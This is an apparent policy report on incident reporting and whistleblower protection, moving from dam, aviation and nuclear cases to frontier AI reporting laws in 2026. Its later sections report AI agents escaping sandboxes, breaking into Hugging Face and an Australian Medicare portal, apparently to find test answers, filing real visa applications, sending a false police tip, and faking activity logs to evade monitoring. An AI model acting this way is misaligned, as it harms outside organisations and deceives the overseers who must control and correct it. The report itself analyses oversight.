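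In the Munich case, 1,456 survivors and relatives of the dead, together with two municipalities, are seeking more than €600 million from TÜV SÜD. dpa-AFX's *270 Tote bei Dammbruch in Brasilien* reports the claimants' view that Brazilian staff raised their doubts with a German engineer before the company decided to certify the dam. The engineer who testified on 2 December said he had not discussed technical questions with the German engineer. Peters, in *Die 600-Millionen-Euro-Klage gegen den TÜV*, reports that two Brazilian engineers contradicted the claimants on a central point. The court is not expected to rule before 2027, and Munich prosecutors have not yet decided whether to bring their own charges.

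Vale's shares also trade in the United States, where the financial regulator, the SEC (2022), accused the company of having manipulated dam audits since 2016. Vale settled for about $56 million without admitting or denying the charges, according to Claims Journal's *Brazilian Miner Vale to Pay $56 Million* (2023).

The courts may take years to establish who at TÜV SÜD and Vale knew what, but the system's weakness is already clear. It reduced a worrying calculation to a declaration that the dam was stable, and it let Vale, which needed the declaration, choose who would make it.

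### Boeing engineers who worked for the FAA

The FAA allows employees of aircraft manufacturers to check designs on its behalf, because it has too few engineers to check everything itself and the manufacturers' engineers know the aircraft better. At Boeing, these employees represented the FAA when they approved a design, but Boeing paid them and decided their promotions.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a faulty sensor triggered software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control.

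MCAS had originally been much weaker. It worked only at high speed, needed signals from two kinds of sensor, and could move the stabiliser on the aircraft's tail by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds, let it move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, and allowed a single sensor to set it off. The US Transportation Department's inspector general later found that some FAA flight test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers did not, nor did the officials who decided what training pilots needed. Those officials agreed to Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

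In 2016 at least one authorised representative asked colleagues at Boeing about MCAS activating repeatedly and about faulty sensor readings, but did not tell the FAA, according to Business Jet Traveler's account of a House Transportation Committee investigation. A Boeing test pilot in a simulator had also needed more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, while federal guidelines assume that pilots will respond within four.

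The House Transportation Committee (2020) found that the representatives had an inherent conflict of interest and that Boeing had concealed crucial information from the FAA. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. A jury acquitted the only one who stood trial.

Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020) reports the committee's finding that FAA managers overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing". A representative who had gone to the FAA might therefore have met the same resistance there.

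Congress kept the delegation system but changed it in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. Manufacturers of large aircraft must now tell the FAA about any system that can change the flight path without a command from the pilots, which includes MCAS. The FAA must approve each representative individually and assign its own advisers to them. The act also prohibits supervisors from interfering with the representatives' work and gives manufacturers' employees the legal protection against retaliation that airline employees already had.

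An expert panel set up under the act reported in February 2024 that Boeing had made interference harder, but that managers could still retaliate against representatives through decisions about their pay and layoff ranking.

### The inspector who wrote to Japan's regulator

Kei Sugaoka was an inspector who had worked for General Electric at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. In the summer of 2000, he told Japan's nuclear regulator about a crack in the plant's steam dryer, which removes water droplets from steam before it reaches the turbine. According to The New York Times' *Safety Becomes Victim in Japan's Nuclear Collusion* (2011), he believed someone was hiding the crack. The plant's operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), would have faced costly repairs if the crack became known.

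Sugaoka signed his letter and gave his address. Nuclear Engineering International quotes Japanese officials as saying that the letter was the first report under a new law protecting people who told regulators about wrongdoing at nuclear facilities.

The regulator, then part of the trade ministry, telephoned TEPCO on 4 July and asked it to check. TEPCO replied by the next day that it could not confirm the problem. The regulator inspected the plant in September and found nothing. On 25 December it asked TEPCO in writing to investigate and enclosed documents with the inspector's name and signature, according to unnamed sources cited in *Agency named Tepco informant* (The Japan Times, 2002). The government had maintained that protecting his identity was a priority.

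TEPCO might have guessed who the writer was even without the signature, because the ministry had asked about a specific dryer in one reactor at a 1989 inspection, and few people could have known about it.

The regulator and TEPCO then exchanged letters for more than a year, with little result. TEPCO's *Outline of Related Events* records that in June 2001 the regulator suggested that TEPCO ask GE for information, and GE replied that the person in charge of the inspection had left the company. *Revelation of Endless N-damage Cover-ups*, by the Citizens' Nuclear Information Center, which campaigns against nuclear power, reports that the regulator later said it had needed time to protect the informant and did not know whether it had the right to investigate. The first reason is hard to accept if the regulator had already given TEPCO the informant's name.

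GE's records ended the deadlock. The regulator asked GE for details, and in May 2002 GE told TEPCO that it had found 24 more suspicious cases. On 29 August the regulator announced that there were 29 cases in total. Four days later TEPCO's chairman and president said they would resign, along with three other senior figures.

In its preliminary findings, the regulator saw no problem in 14 of the 29 cases but said that 6 might have breached technical requirements. The most serious cases involved cracks in the steel shrouds around the cores of five reactors. TEPCO admitted that the English version of an inspection report on one shroud mentioned signs of cracks that the Japanese version omitted.

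The regulator said the 29 cases did not seriously affect safety, but by April 2003 TEPCO had shut down all 17 of its reactors for checks. Other companies also admitted to unreported cracks. Modern Power Systems' *More utilities drawn into inspection scandal* reported that Hitachi and Toshiba had done the inspections at some of the TEPCO reactors identified later, so the problem was not confined to GE. In 2007 TEPCO admitted that it had falsified technical data nearly 200 times between 1977 and 2002, according to Dawn's *Japan firm admits it falsified data at N-plants*.

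### How the NRC handles a worker's allegation

The NRC would probably have treated Sugaoka's letter differently. When someone makes an allegation, a board of NRC managers and specialists normally meets within 30 days to decide what to do. It can send inspectors, refer suspected wrongdoing to the agency's investigators, or ask the plant's owner to look into the matter and reply in writing.

The NRC often asks the owner about an allegation, because the owner has the records and the staff. It generally avoids doing so if asking would reveal who complained, or if the accused managers would be the ones answering. In Japan the regulator asked TEPCO first, although TEPCO was accused of falsifying its reports.

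When the NRC finishes looking into a complaint, it writes to the person who made it and explains what it found. That person can point out anything the inspectors have misunderstood. The NRC does not promise complete secrecy. It may disclose the person's name if a court orders it to, or if it can't otherwise deal with an urgent safety problem.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can fine an employer for punishing workers who raise safety concerns, but it can't give anyone their job back. A worker who wants to be reinstated has to complain to the Labor Department within 180 days, and the process can be long.

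### An engineer's duty to warn

Workers usually have a right to report a danger, and engineers may have a duty to do so. The code of ethics of the US National Society of Professional Engineers requires members to put public safety first. If someone overrules their judgement and this endangers life or property, they must notify their employer or client and any other appropriate authority.

State licensing boards have similar rules and can take away an engineer's licence. In a 1985 opinion, California's attorney general concluded that an engineer who finds a building in imminent danger of collapse in an earthquake must warn the occupants if the client intends to do nothing. If warning them isn't feasible, the engineer must warn the local building officials. This duty applies even if the client wants the findings kept confidential.

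These duties have two large gaps. First, most US states allow engineers who work for manufacturers to practise without a licence, so a licensing board has no authority over them. Second, an engineer has to decide when a doubt has become a danger. The TÜV SÜD engineer who wrote about the factor of safety had doubts, but his colleagues could argue about the method until they had a number they were willing to sign.

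In 1978, after the Citicorp tower in New York had opened, its structural engineer, William LeMessurier, calculated that its bolted joints were too weak for certain winds. He had a duty to report the danger, and he told the owner and the city even though he expected lawsuits and the end of his career. Welders strengthened the joints at night, and his reputation survived. The owner and the city did not tell people nearby how serious the danger was, and the full story came out only in 1995.

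### CROSS, a confidential scheme for structures

Few engineers face a choice as stark as LeMessurier's. More often they notice a bad detail in a drawing or a wrongly installed beam and correct it without telling anyone outside the project. Since 2005 British engineers have been able to report such cases to CROSS (now short for Collaborative Reporting for Safer Structures). It expanded to cover fire safety in 2021.

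CROSS resembles NASA's system for pilots. The engineering institutions that back it are separate from the regulator. Its staff know who sent each report but remove names and other identifying details. Experts then comment on what went wrong, and CROSS publishes the report with their comments so that other engineers can check their own projects. It does not investigate individual buildings or order repairs.

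British builders used a lightweight concrete called RAAC in many roofs from the 1950s onwards. In 2018 part of a school roof in Kent collapsed at a weekend, when nobody was inside. The safety committee linked to CROSS issued an alert in May 2019 and recommended that owners consider replacing RAAC planks installed before 1980. In August 2023, after further failures, the government told more than 100 schools in England to close buildings or rooms that contained RAAC.

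The alert gave owners good advice, but they had to find the concrete and pay to replace it. The Building Safety Act 2022 has since required the people responsible for tall residential buildings to report serious structural and fire dangers to a regulator that can order them to act. CROSS still takes voluntary reports about other buildings and about smaller problems.

### Who chooses, who is protected and who must answer?

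The Gujarat experiment is strong evidence for taking the choice of auditor away from the firm. It is less clear how well this would work for a dam. A college can check a pollution reading by measuring again a week later, whereas two competent engineers can disagree about the strength of wet sand. There may also be few specialists to choose from, and a new one needs time to learn the structure. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in such cases. A regulator could choose the engineer and bill the owner, which would remove the pressure on the consultants who review dams like Edenville.

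If owners keep the right to choose their auditors, the regulator at least needs to know when they replace one. An owner can drop a firm that is unwilling to sign off on a dam's safety and hire another, as prosecutors say Vale did with Potamos. US companies that sell shares to the public must disclose when they change their financial auditor and whether they had disagreed with the previous one. A similar rule for dams would have given Brazil's mining agency a reason to ask Potamos what it had found.

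Keeping names secret protects a pilot who reports a confusing runway sign, because hundreds of pilots have seen it. Secrecy did little for Sugaoka and would do little for a Boeing engineer who was the only person to question a particular sensor. They need protection from dismissal and from less obvious penalties, such as a small pay rise, which are harder to prove. An outsider paid by the regulator has less to lose but is also less likely to notice the problem.

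People who report problems also need a reply from someone with the power to act. Japan's regulator had a signed letter from Sugaoka, an inspector, and for nearly two years it mostly passed questions to the company he had accused. Requiring the regulator to decide by a deadline and give written reasons would have made that harder. It would also have given Sugaoka a chance to object that the regulator was asking the wrong people.

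## What must AI developers report, and to whom?

Kei Sugaoka could point Japan's regulator to a crack in one steam dryer. At an AI developer, the hazard may be a model, the trained program behind a product such as ChatGPT, and the developer can run thousands of copies of it at once. The main worry is agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, for example by browsing the web and running code they have written. In 2026, agents that companies were training or testing broke into outsiders' computer systems.

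The developer usually holds the only full record of what an AI agent did. A company may notice an intruder on its server, but it can't easily tell whether the intruder was an AI agent, or whose agent it was. AI regulators therefore depend on developers even more than dam regulators depend on dam owners, because anyone can look at a dam.

In December 2026, developers of the most capable models had binding reporting duties in the European Union and California. The US government had published voluntary practices. The table compares all three.

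| | EU AI Act, Article 55 | California, SB 53 | US federal practices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Serious incident: death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; a breach of fundamental rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | Critical safety incident: certain events that cause harm, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk | Control incident: an agent's significant uninstructed action that compromises its operator's controls |
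| Clock | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days for firms that signed the EU's code of practice | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No binding deadline |
| Recipient | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The state Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, the police or another suitable authority | Specialist centres at two federal agencies |
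| Near misses | Not covered | Mostly not covered | Covered |
| Training and internal use | Unclear before a model goes on the market | Internal use covered, with regular summaries of its risks from large developers | The main subject |
| Confidentiality | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information | Reports exempt from the state's public records law | Silent on legal privilege |
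| Maximum penalty | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | None |

Suppose an agent in a training run escapes from its sandbox, the sealed-off computer environment meant to contain it, and spends a night inside another company's server without damaging anything. Under the federal practices, this is a control incident. In California, it isn't a critical safety incident unless the agent also deceived its developer in a way that showed a catastrophe had become materially more likely. Whether it counts under the EU's rules is disputed. The federal practices therefore have the widest definition, but they are voluntary.

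### The European Union

Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must track and document serious incidents and report them, along with possible corrective measures, to the European Commission's AI Office.

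The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads "directly or indirectly" to one of the harms in the table. The word "indirectly" means the duty can cover a model whose bad advice led a person to make a dangerous mistake. Harm to infrastructure must be "serious and irreversible", so a hospital network that fails for a day and then recovers might not count. The developer may also be slow to hear about an incident, since many models reach the public inside products that other companies sell.

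In *AI Goes Off Script*, an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, Fischer and Presta (2026) point out that the definition of a serious incident arguably leaves out an intrusion that causes none of the listed harms. The Commission's guidelines state that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but they aren't binding. The question matters in practice because the AI Office has opened an investigation into how OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reported an attack by its agents.

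More exact deadlines come from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Developers can sign the code as a way of showing that they comply with the Act. Those that sign agree to send a first report within:

- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model)
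- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law

These periods start when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. The developer then sends an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Allowing more time for a death than for a cyberattack makes sense because a quick report is most useful when the harm could still spread.

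Firms that signed the code have agreed to report serious breaches within five days, which partly makes up for the doubt about the Act's definition. But the Commission can fine a developer only for breaking the Act. A firm that ignored the code could argue that an intrusion without lasting damage was not a serious incident under the Act.

It is also unclear whether the Act covers events that occur before a model goes on the market. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before that point, except for testing in real-world conditions. Under the Commission's guidelines, however, the duties for the most capable models apply throughout a model's life, starting with its main training run. An agent that escapes during training has not reached the market, but it may already be acting in the real world. Until a court decides, a developer can argue that the Act doesn't cover such an event.

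The duty to report has applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents and information, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require a developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine a developer that supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. These broad powers, like the subpoenas that US agencies use, work best once the regulator suspects a problem.

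Article 73 separately requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to report serious incidents to national authorities. They must normally report within 15 days, or sooner for deaths and disrupted infrastructure. This duty will matter mainly once the EU's other rules for high-risk systems apply. The EU has postponed those rules to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws.

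### What counts as an incident in California?

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. According to The National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026), it applies to any "frontier developer" that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties.

The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

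- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
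- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

The definition became narrower shortly before the bill passed. *SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature's analysis for members of the state Assembly, lists amendments made by 5 September 2025, including one that limited certain categories to events that "actually result in harm". Under the final wording, if a thief copied the weights of a dangerous model, the developer would not have to report it until somebody was hurt. A regulator trying to prevent harm most needs to hear about the theft before then. At the end of November 2026, Fischer and Presta still considered the definition narrow and concluded that no known escape by an AI agent had clearly met it.

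Deception is the only category that can require a report before any harm occurs. But the developer has to judge whether the deception materially increased the risk of a catastrophe, and reasonable engineers could disagree about that for months. The US rule for hydropower dams requires owners to report any condition that "might compromise" safety, so they have less discretion to decide that a sign isn't serious enough.

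The 24-hour duty is also narrower than it appears. In the text that the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces, it applies if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but most kinds of critical safety incident are defined as involving harm that has already happened. Suppose a developer loses control of an agent that has entered a hospital's network but has not yet hurt anyone. Read literally, SB 53 would leave it to the developer whether to give an urgent warning, unless the agent had also deceived the developer in the way the law describes.

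### What California receives

A report to the Office of Emergency Services must give the event's date, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. A developer that later learns more may amend its report but doesn't have to, whereas a US nuclear licensee must keep the NRC informed.

Three business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, objected that the 15-day deadline was inflexible because a developer might not have all the facts by then. They also wanted developers to have at least 60 days to correct a violation before the state could punish it. The objection to the deadline is weak, because the law requires little information in the first report and does not demand a full account of the causes within 15 days.

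Members of the public can also report incidents. The agency must review reports from developers, but it can choose whether to review those from the public. A company that finds a stray agent on its server can therefore report it, but has no assurance that an official will read the report.

Large developers must also send the agency summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of models that the public cannot yet use, perhaps to write software or do research. According to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the state's page for submitting reports, they must do this every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that they choose.

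These summaries are the part of SB 53 most likely to reveal a hazard before an incident, because they are required even when nothing has gone wrong. But the developer both assesses the risk and summarises the assessment. At Edenville, reviewers repeated the conclusion of the 1991 slope calculation for decades without mentioning doubts about the soil samples it relied on. A summary of an AI risk assessment could omit its assumptions in the same way, so the California agency would need staff who knew enough to ask for them. Legislative analysts expected the agency's new duties to cost perhaps a few million dollars a year.

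The business groups also worried that criminals or foreign governments might steal the summaries. The law limits access to officials who need the information, and exempts the summaries and incident reports from public records requests. From 2027 the agency must publish a yearly report on incidents that anonymises and combines the details. Because there are only a handful of large developers, the agency may struggle to publish anything useful without revealing which one had the incident.

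The September amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The extended model of self-reporting gives an idea of the effect. If reporting carries no penalty of its own, a firm will report when:

c ≤ pF / (1 − p)

Suppose a firm that conceals a warning sign has a 20 per cent chance of being found out by the state, and would then bear the cost of disclosure as well as a fine. A $10 million fine would persuade it to report if disclosure would cost it up to $2.5 million. With a $1 million fine, the limit is $250,000. A company with revenue above $500 million could lose far more than either sum by delaying a product. The damage to its reputation if people discovered the concealment might deter it more than the fine.

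The state can also accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of its own reporting rules, if the federal standard is at least as strict and is meant to deal with catastrophic risk. A developer that opts for the federal standard and then fails to meet it breaks California law. Voluntary federal guidance could become binding in this way, though guidance that lets firms decide whether to report would hardly be as strict as a duty to report within 15 days.

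New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the beginning of 2027. Both give developers 72 hours to report an incident, and Fischer and Presta describe their definitions as essentially the same as California's. New York can fine a repeat offender up to $3 million. The shorter deadline will help officials respond to a death or a large loss, but it doesn't apply to an escape that falls outside the definition.

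### Protection for workers who report AI dangers

SB 53 forbids frontier developers from retaliating against an employee who reports concerns to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. The protection applies if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for these reports. An employee who wins a retaliation case can recover lawyers' fees.

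The business groups argued that California already protected people who report illegal conduct or unsafe workplaces, and that "substantial danger" was too subjective for a field where experts disagree about risk. But the older protections mostly cover reports of violations, and a company can train a dangerous model without breaking any rule. A worker's report may also be the state's only way to learn of an event that the company has decided isn't a critical safety incident.

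The protection has two large gaps. It covers only employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who comes across a problem by chance may have to rely on the older laws. The September amendments also removed contractors from the protection. Sugaoka was a contractor at Fukushima, and AI developers pay outside firms to test their models. The EU's whistleblower directive, which protects people who report breaches of the AI Act, covers contractors.

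### The US government's demand and its voluntary practices

In early October 2026 the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said that AI developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly repair any harm. The statement came after Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed that a model had filed visa applications on a live government website during testing. Hoefer (2026) writes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the force then put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process for companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents.

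Companies, particularly those that sell to the government, will find a White House demand hard to ignore. But it isn't a statute or a regulation, and Fischer and Presta found no federal law that clearly required companies to report an agent's escape. As Hoefer describes it, the demand also doesn't specify what counts as an incident or how soon "immediately" is. Settling those questions is presumably part of Michael's job.

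On 16 October, the day after the force's first formal meeting, three federal agencies published ten practices for handling incidents that occur while training and evaluating AI agents. The agencies were the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards; the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency; and CISA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps to defend civilian networks. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that the document uses the term "SI control incident" because an executive order told agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

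The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* defines a control incident as one or more agents taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures their operator uses to limit the task or keep humans in charge. An event can count even if nobody outside the company is harmed. Examples include unauthorised payments, messages to outsiders and movements of physical machinery. A control near miss is an event that didn't become a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

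"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to do what it did. If an agent sends out confidential files because a stranger hid instructions in a web page, the agencies attribute the event mainly to the attacker. The event is a control incident if the agent sends the same files without being told to. This distinction is useful for research because the two events need different remedies. It works less well as a reporting threshold because a developer may have to investigate for weeks to learn why the agent acted. The NRC's two-stage reports avoid this problem by letting firms explain the cause in the second stage.

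The practices ask a developer to tell the parties whose systems its agents entered and to meet any existing legal duties, such as reporting cybersecurity incidents to CISA. The developer should then voluntarily send details of control incidents and near misses to the specialist centres at NIST and the NSA. Those reports should focus on what the agent did without permission and why, as well as any computer it compromised.

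They also cover the evidence that an honest report depends on. Developers should keep tamper-resistant, time-stamped logs that let them reconstruct an agent's actions, and preserve the model's weights as far as an investigation requires. People should verify the key facts, with cross-checks by models from a different family than the model that caused the incident. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, CISA said the guidance was particularly for unreleased agents with reduced safeguards. The EU's duty is least certain for those agents.

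None of this directly binds anyone, but an article by lawyers in The National Law Review predicts that the practices will become a benchmark for reasonable care and that the definitions will appear in contracts and insurance questionnaires. A developer that ignores the practices could then have trouble defending itself in a lawsuit.

The same prospect may discourage frank reports. Hoefer notes that a candid account of what failed, and of what engineers knew at the time, would be as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. The practices don't cover legal privilege, the rule that lets a client keep some communications with lawyers out of court. The article in The National Law Review advises companies to consider having their lawyers direct investigations to preserve this privilege. That is sensible for a company, but it could keep the most useful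 findings from reaching NIST.

MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST intends to revise its general guidance on computer incidents and may add a separate section on AI systems that cause harm through misuse or malfunction. The agency will also examine what information AI incident reports should contain.

### Australia's plans

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August, and found that at most seven (fewer than 30 per cent) had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The countries were not a representative sample, so the share could differ elsewhere.

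Australia began designing a system after an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics website belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. On 10 November 2026 the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the incident. It also announced it would legislate safety duties for frontier AI companies and set up a regulator to enforce them.

Press reports that day could make the duty to report sound more settled than it was. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website*, an early version of a Reuters story, stated that Australia "will make it mandatory" for companies to report immediately when their models go rogue. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a note by an Australian law firm, says the review only recommended considering mandatory reporting within set times. The reporting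 would cover misaligned behaviour (roughly, an AI system acting against its developers' intentions) and cyber incidents caused by agents.

The government went further than the review by promising legislation, but it published no draft. Under its proposal, companies would have to:

- maintain security controls throughout development and deployment
- identify and manage serious risks
- allow independent evaluation of their models
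- notify the government of incidents rapidly
- publish their safety and security frameworks
- respond to updated standards

The announcement set no start date, didn't define "rapidly", and gave no test for which companies or models the duties would cover. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the government expected to give more details by the end of 2026 and to introduce the law in parliament in 2027. The government had not released the full review, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, suggested that this was for national security reasons.

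The review also suggested changes to criminal law, including a new offence for a developer that fails to take reasonable steps to prevent its model from causing harm. It also recommended exploring protections for people and firms that report incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities. These two ideas could easily conflict. If prosecutors can use a company's report to show that it failed to take reasonable steps, its lawyers will want to wait before sending one. Piper Alderman notes that the announcement did not mention any limit on how the government could use what companies disclose.

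Australia does not yet require AI developers to report breaches by their agents. OpenAI and Anthropic told its parliament in October that they would welcome such a duty, according to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. They acknowledged that they could currently choose whether to notify anyone.

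## Did the AI reporting rules work in 2026?

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into files on an Australian government website. OpenAI told the government on 10 September. No Australian law required the company to report the breach. California and the EU had reporting laws, but these revealed few of the year's incidents. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, found that the public had learned of recent incidents only from independent researchers, government evaluators, the AI firms and the companies their agents had breached.

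The table gives the main incidents. A dash marks a step for which press accounts gave no date.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer found it | Notice to those affected | Notice to a regulator or government | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic models entered three organisations' systems | From April | By 30 July | – | European Commission, before publication | 30 July |
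| OpenAI agents took over a disused German wiki | Spring, for two months | Weeks before 5 September | – | European Commission, date withheld | By 5 September |
| An Anthropic model filed US visa applications | May and August | By early October | By early October | The same notice | By 9 October |
| An OpenAI agent opened files on Australia's Medicare statistics portal | June | August | 10 September | The same e-mail | By 23 September |
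| OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face already knew | European Commission, before OpenAI's announcement | 16 July |
| An Anthropic model sent a false tip to Philadelphia police | July | Late September | Early October | – | By 9 October |
| A Google model entered three companies' systems | By late July | – | – | – | 18 September |

The list is probably incomplete. OpenAI lets affected organisations decide whether it names them, and otherwise publishes only a general account. In July, KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only developers to have disclosed such escapes, and asked how many other developers had not disclosed theirs. By 18 September, Google and Meta had disclosed incidents too.

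### The Medicare portal

The agent gained unauthorised access to public and non-public files on the portal. OpenAI discovered the breach only in August, during a review of old records begun after the Hugging Face attack. Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, said the review covered 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of data and that AI flagged material for people to examine, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore's call for AI incident transparency*.

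The size of the review helps explain why OpenAI took until August to find the breach, but not why it then took until 10 September to tell Australia. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI later apologised and admitted it should have shared its preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its internal investigation.

OpenAI sent its notice by e-mail to a public mailbox. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, complained about the delay and the choice of mailbox, and said he had expressed Australia's "extreme concern" to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. A public mailbox may have nobody on duty who can recognise an urgent security notice, whereas a US nuclear plant has to call an operations centre that is staffed day and night.

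Lehane accepted that OpenAI should have been "a lot faster". On 15 October he promised that it would contact affected organisations as soon as it was confident an incident had occurred, but he did not commit to a deadline. That leaves OpenAI to decide when the promise takes effect. Two days earlier, Singapore had asked AI companies to share details immediately so that governments could follow events as they happened.

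Lehane also pointed out that some governments want a thorough analysis before a company contacts them, while others want to know as soon as the company does. But a company can give early notice and send a full analysis later. OpenAI could have sent Australia a few sentences in August naming the portal and the month of the breach, then a full report in September.

### How much delay could a deadline have removed?

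Slow detection and slow notification need different remedies, because a reporting deadline that runs from discovery affects only notification. Companies have mostly given months instead of exact dates, so the delays below are ranges.

| Incident | From the event to discovery | From discovery to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 7 to 9 days | The victim already knew |
| Medicare portal | 32 to 91 days | 10 to 40 days |
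| Philadelphia police tip | 52 to 91 days | Less than three weeks |

In July, an Anthropic model submitted the police tip, a false report of a homicide. Hoefer writes that Anthropic detected it in late September and told the department in early October. The police criticised a delay of roughly two months in detecting and reporting it. Most of that delay came before Anthropic knew about the false report.

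Suppose that the Medicare breach happened on 15 June and OpenAI found it on 15 August. Australia then learned of the breach 87 days after it happened, and OpenAI itself did not know for the first 61 of those days. If a law had required OpenAI to report within 72 hours of discovery, as New York's will, the delay would have been 64 days, about a quarter shorter. For the police tip, suppose that the event happened on 15 July, was discovered on 25 September and was reported on 5 October. The 72-hour deadline would have cut the delay from 82 days to 75. California's 15-day deadline would have made no difference in this second case, because the report came 10 days after discovery.

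Slow detection was therefore the larger problem in both cases, and it let at least one fault recur. The model that filed the visa applications was supposed to complete a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said that nobody had compromised its systems.

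Little harm came of this, but the May applications were a warning sign. If Anthropic had noticed them and fixed the cause, the August ones would probably not have happened. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government, at least four months after the first applications.

Anthropic's earlier incident also took months to come out. Anadolu Agency (July 2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that the faulty tests dated back to April. The company disclosed them on 30 July, so the earliest intrusion went undisclosed to the public for 91 to 120 days.

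A strict deadline could also discourage companies from looking for incidents. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching its old records, and the search led to a dispute with a government. Rules that penalize late reporting therefore need to also require companies to monitor their agents and keep records. Otherwise, the penalties will fall mainly on the companies that look for incidents.

### Hugging Face and California's threshold

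In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and had turned off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. Some agents got out of the sandbox and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently because they reasoned that it might hold the answers to the test.

*OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, August 2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face detected the attack, stopped it without OpenAI's help and disclosed it on 16 July. By then it had counted more than 17,000 automated actions but did not yet know whose agents were responsible. OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents on 20 July, nine days after the attack began.

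Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that the law was not meant to require a report of every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

Snow was evidently right about the three categories that require harm, because nobody had died or been injured and the damage was far below $1 billion. The deception category is harder to rule out. On 26 August METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks like an attempt to deceive the developer and evade its monitoring.

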